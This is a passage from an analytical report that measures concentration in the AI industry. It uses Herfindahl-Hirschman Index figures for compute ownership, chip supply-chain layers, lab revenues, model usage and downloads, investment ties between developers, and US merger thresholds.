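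The same chips at the same five labs therefore give an HHI of either 2,220 or below 1,000. The higher figure is better for studying the balance among the leaders, while the lower one shows how much compute they could still take over from other users, who run workloads ranging from recommendation systems to open-weight models.

### Changing the layer

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the compute it could track in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total because of the TPU chips it designs. If the other four had equal shares, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the HHI, and an unequal split would add more.

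Concentration is far higher among the companies that supply the chipmakers. Akimitsu calculated the HHI for many layers of the industry as of July 2026, including these:

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models through OpenRouter | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory, used beside AI chips | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
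| Advanced packaging, which joins chips to memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

When a source groups small firms together, Akimitsu includes them in the total but leaves their squared shares out of the sum, so the concentration figures are minimums.

ASML trains no frontier models, yet it could slow down every developer that needs new chips by refusing to sell its machines. A researcher who calculated the HHI only for developers would miss this kind of control.

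### Revenue

Revenue is a useful check because it shows who can pay for the next generation of models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion by the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August. It also cites an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. On these figures, the two companies would have about 53 percent of the market and contribute about 1,460 points to the HHI.

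The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives a much higher share, but only of AI start-ups' revenue, which leaves out Google and Meta.

Annualised revenue takes a recent period's sales and assumes they continue for a year, so it can be far above what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was just over $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*), which annualises to just over $46 billion. One company's quarterly revenue is therefore not comparable with another's annualised figure.

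The two companies also count sales through cloud providers differently. Semafor reports that when a customer spends a dollar on OpenAI's models through a cloud partner, OpenAI records its share of about 20 cents. Anthropic records the whole dollar and treats the cloud provider's share as an expense. The Decoder explains that Anthropic considers itself the main provider in these sales, while OpenAI considers Microsoft the main provider for sales on Microsoft's cloud. US accounting rules allow both methods.

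A researcher can restate either company's revenue using the other's method, but the size of the correction differs greatly depending on which one is restated. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes a source who said that using OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent. That would reduce the two companies' contribution to the HHI from about 1,460 to roughly 1,300.

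Using Anthropic's method for OpenAI could matter much more, because OpenAI keeps only 20 cents of each dollar of sales through cloud partners. Epoch AI records $50 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI in September 2026. It had to discard earlier reports of nearly $70 billion, which came from investors' attempts to include the money that cloud partners kept. A difference of $20 billion implies cloud sales of about $25 billion. Semafor's source put the difference at up to $8 billion, so the correction is large but uncertain.

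The full value of sales is a better measure of how much customers depend on each developer's models, while the amount the developer keeps is a better guide to how much it can spend on research. Better data are also coming, since Anthropic's public filing for a stock market listing now includes accounts to the end of September, according to Sacra.

### Usage

Akimitsu's usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19 percent of the activity, and every other provider had less than 16 percent. Chinese developers together had about 66 percent, and American developers had 33 percent.

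OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data in their own study because they found it skewed towards models without a service of their own. The data also leaves out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. You and Bye found that every other company dedicated to developing models, including the Chinese labs, had annualised revenue of less than $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. Low prices explain some of the contrast with OpenRouter, but revenue that low would still be very hard to reconcile with a two-thirds share of worldwide use.

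Longpre and colleagues measured concentration using downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Their data cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads but exclude closed models such as Claude. They also had to decide whom to credit when somebody adapts a model. Three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example to run on ordinary computers, had over 22 percent of recent downloads. Crediting those downloads to the original developers shows more accurately who trains the models people use.

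### Ties between developers

All these measures treat each developer as independent, but many developers own parts of one another or depend on the same suppliers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents. Their data cover the 48 months from November 2022 to October 2026, and link Microsoft with OpenAI in every month and Anthropic with Google in 44.

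Several of these relationships combine investment with large purchases:

- Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which committed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
- Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, according to Inter Capital. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, as SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports.
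- Nvidia invested in xAI, which trains its models on Nvidia's chips.
- ASML bought about 11 percent of Mistral and gained a seat on the committee that advises on its strategy.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, the owner of a rival lab, covers part of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1. Inter Capital puts the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025. SpaceX now earns a large income from its rival's success, and a fault at one site could interrupt both labs' work.

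Google invests in Anthropic and supplies many of its chips. If two firms with shares *a* and *b* acted as one, the HHI would rise by 2*ab*. Treating Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a single developer would therefore raise the five-lab HHI by about 1,000 points, from 2,220 to 3,220, and lower the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 3.1.

This is an upper limit for that pair, because Google doesn't control Anthropic, which has other suppliers of computing power. Ties can also loosen. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was no longer exclusive by April 2026. A reasonable approach is to publish the HHI with and without the closest ties, since nobody can say exactly how much influence a minority stake or a chip contract brings.

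### The merger threshold

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800. They lowered the threshold from 2,500 in their 2023 merger guidelines. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has said the guidelines will stay in force (MLex, *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain*).

The five-lab figure of 2,220 is above this threshold, and the OpenRouter figure of 1,150 is well below it. Under the guidelines, a merger is also presumed harmful if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. On the five-lab figures, a merger between any two of the labs would meet both conditions, since even a merger of the two smallest, Meta and SpaceXAI, would raise the HHI by about 330 points.

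The change in the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) may be more informative than its level. *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) finds that rules based only on the change in the HHI may be better than the 2023 US merger guidelines at detecting mergers that let the combined firm raise prices.

Compute shares, however, differ from the market shares used in competition law. A competition authority would first identify which products customers could switch between, then measure sales of those products. Even then, a high HHI doesn't prove that firms have the power to raise prices, because the leaders may have grown by offering better products.

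The threshold is even less useful for judging control over a dangerous capability. Suppose five equal developers can build a system capable of serious cyberattacks, giving an HHI of 2,000. A sixth developer with 1 percent of the compute then learns to do the same. The HHI falls to about 1,960, which looks like healthier competition, but six organisations could now cause a disaster instead of five.

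The index can also miss a monopoly. If one of the five labs secretly develops a capability that the others lack, the effective number for that capability is one, even if the chips are evenly divided among all five. Analysts should count the organisations that have a capability if they are worried that it is dangerous, and look for a large lead if they are worried about concentration of power.

### The case that the field is concentrating

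The leading developers have been acquiring chips faster than everyone else. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20 percent and their compute continued to quadruple each year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If the two companies split that 80 percent evenly, they would contribute 3,200 points to the HHI.

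This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the two labs would increasingly depend on the total supply of chips, which may not grow fast enough. But their revenue suggests the same trend. Their combined annualised revenue was $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. More revenue pays for more compute, which helps produce better models and attract more revenue. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's.

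Anthropic's growth has also ended OpenAI's dominance within the pair. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had about $1 billion of their combined $6.5 billion. By August 2026, it had $65 billion of $105 billion. The HHI for the two companies alone fell from about 7,400 to 5,300. The top of the industry has become more balanced even as other companies have found it harder to keep up.

Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, because the Gini coefficient and the share of relationships held by the top 10 percent of organisations have both increased. This evidence is weaker, partly because the effective number in their data has risen too, which means the HHI has fallen. The Gini coefficient may have increased largely because many small companies joined the network. Cen and colleagues also started their search from 36 large model providers, and their shares count each organisation's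 relationships, regardless of size.

### The case that it is spreading

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) argues that competition has increased in the market for running AI models. Du finds that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent. Du classes the 2026 market as moderately concentrated using the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but it is still highly concentrated under the current guidelines. It is also unclear where the market shares come from, because the datasets Du describes cover prices, training costs and models, not sales.

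Prices are better evidence. When DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. A developer with a small market share can put pressure on the leader's prices if its model is good enough.

Downloads of open-weight models also became less concentrated for several years. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025. Concentration began to rise again that year, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models together accounted for 14 percent of downloads. Chinese models had 17.1 percent of recent downloads and American models 15.8 percent. Models from individuals and international online groups made up most of the rest.

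The growth of Chinese developers spreads the field across more companies but not many more countries, so negotiators may have many companies to deal with but only two governments. In Akimitsu's sample of 164 frontier models from 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. (Stanford HAI's smaller set of notable models puts the United States ahead.) The HHI by developer was about 490, the same as for about 20 developers with equal shares. The HHI by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the latest figure comes from only 23 models.

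The evidence on compute and revenue suggests that the ability to build the most advanced models is becoming more concentrated, while the ability to use fairly advanced ones is spreading. Both trends can continue together. When DeepSeek releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a system that is months behind the leaders, but they don't gain the chips or money to train its successor. Efficient developers such as DeepSeek are the main reason to doubt that the ability to build these models is concentrating. If they can stay near the frontier with far less compute than their rivals, shares of the world's chips will understate how many organisations can compete.
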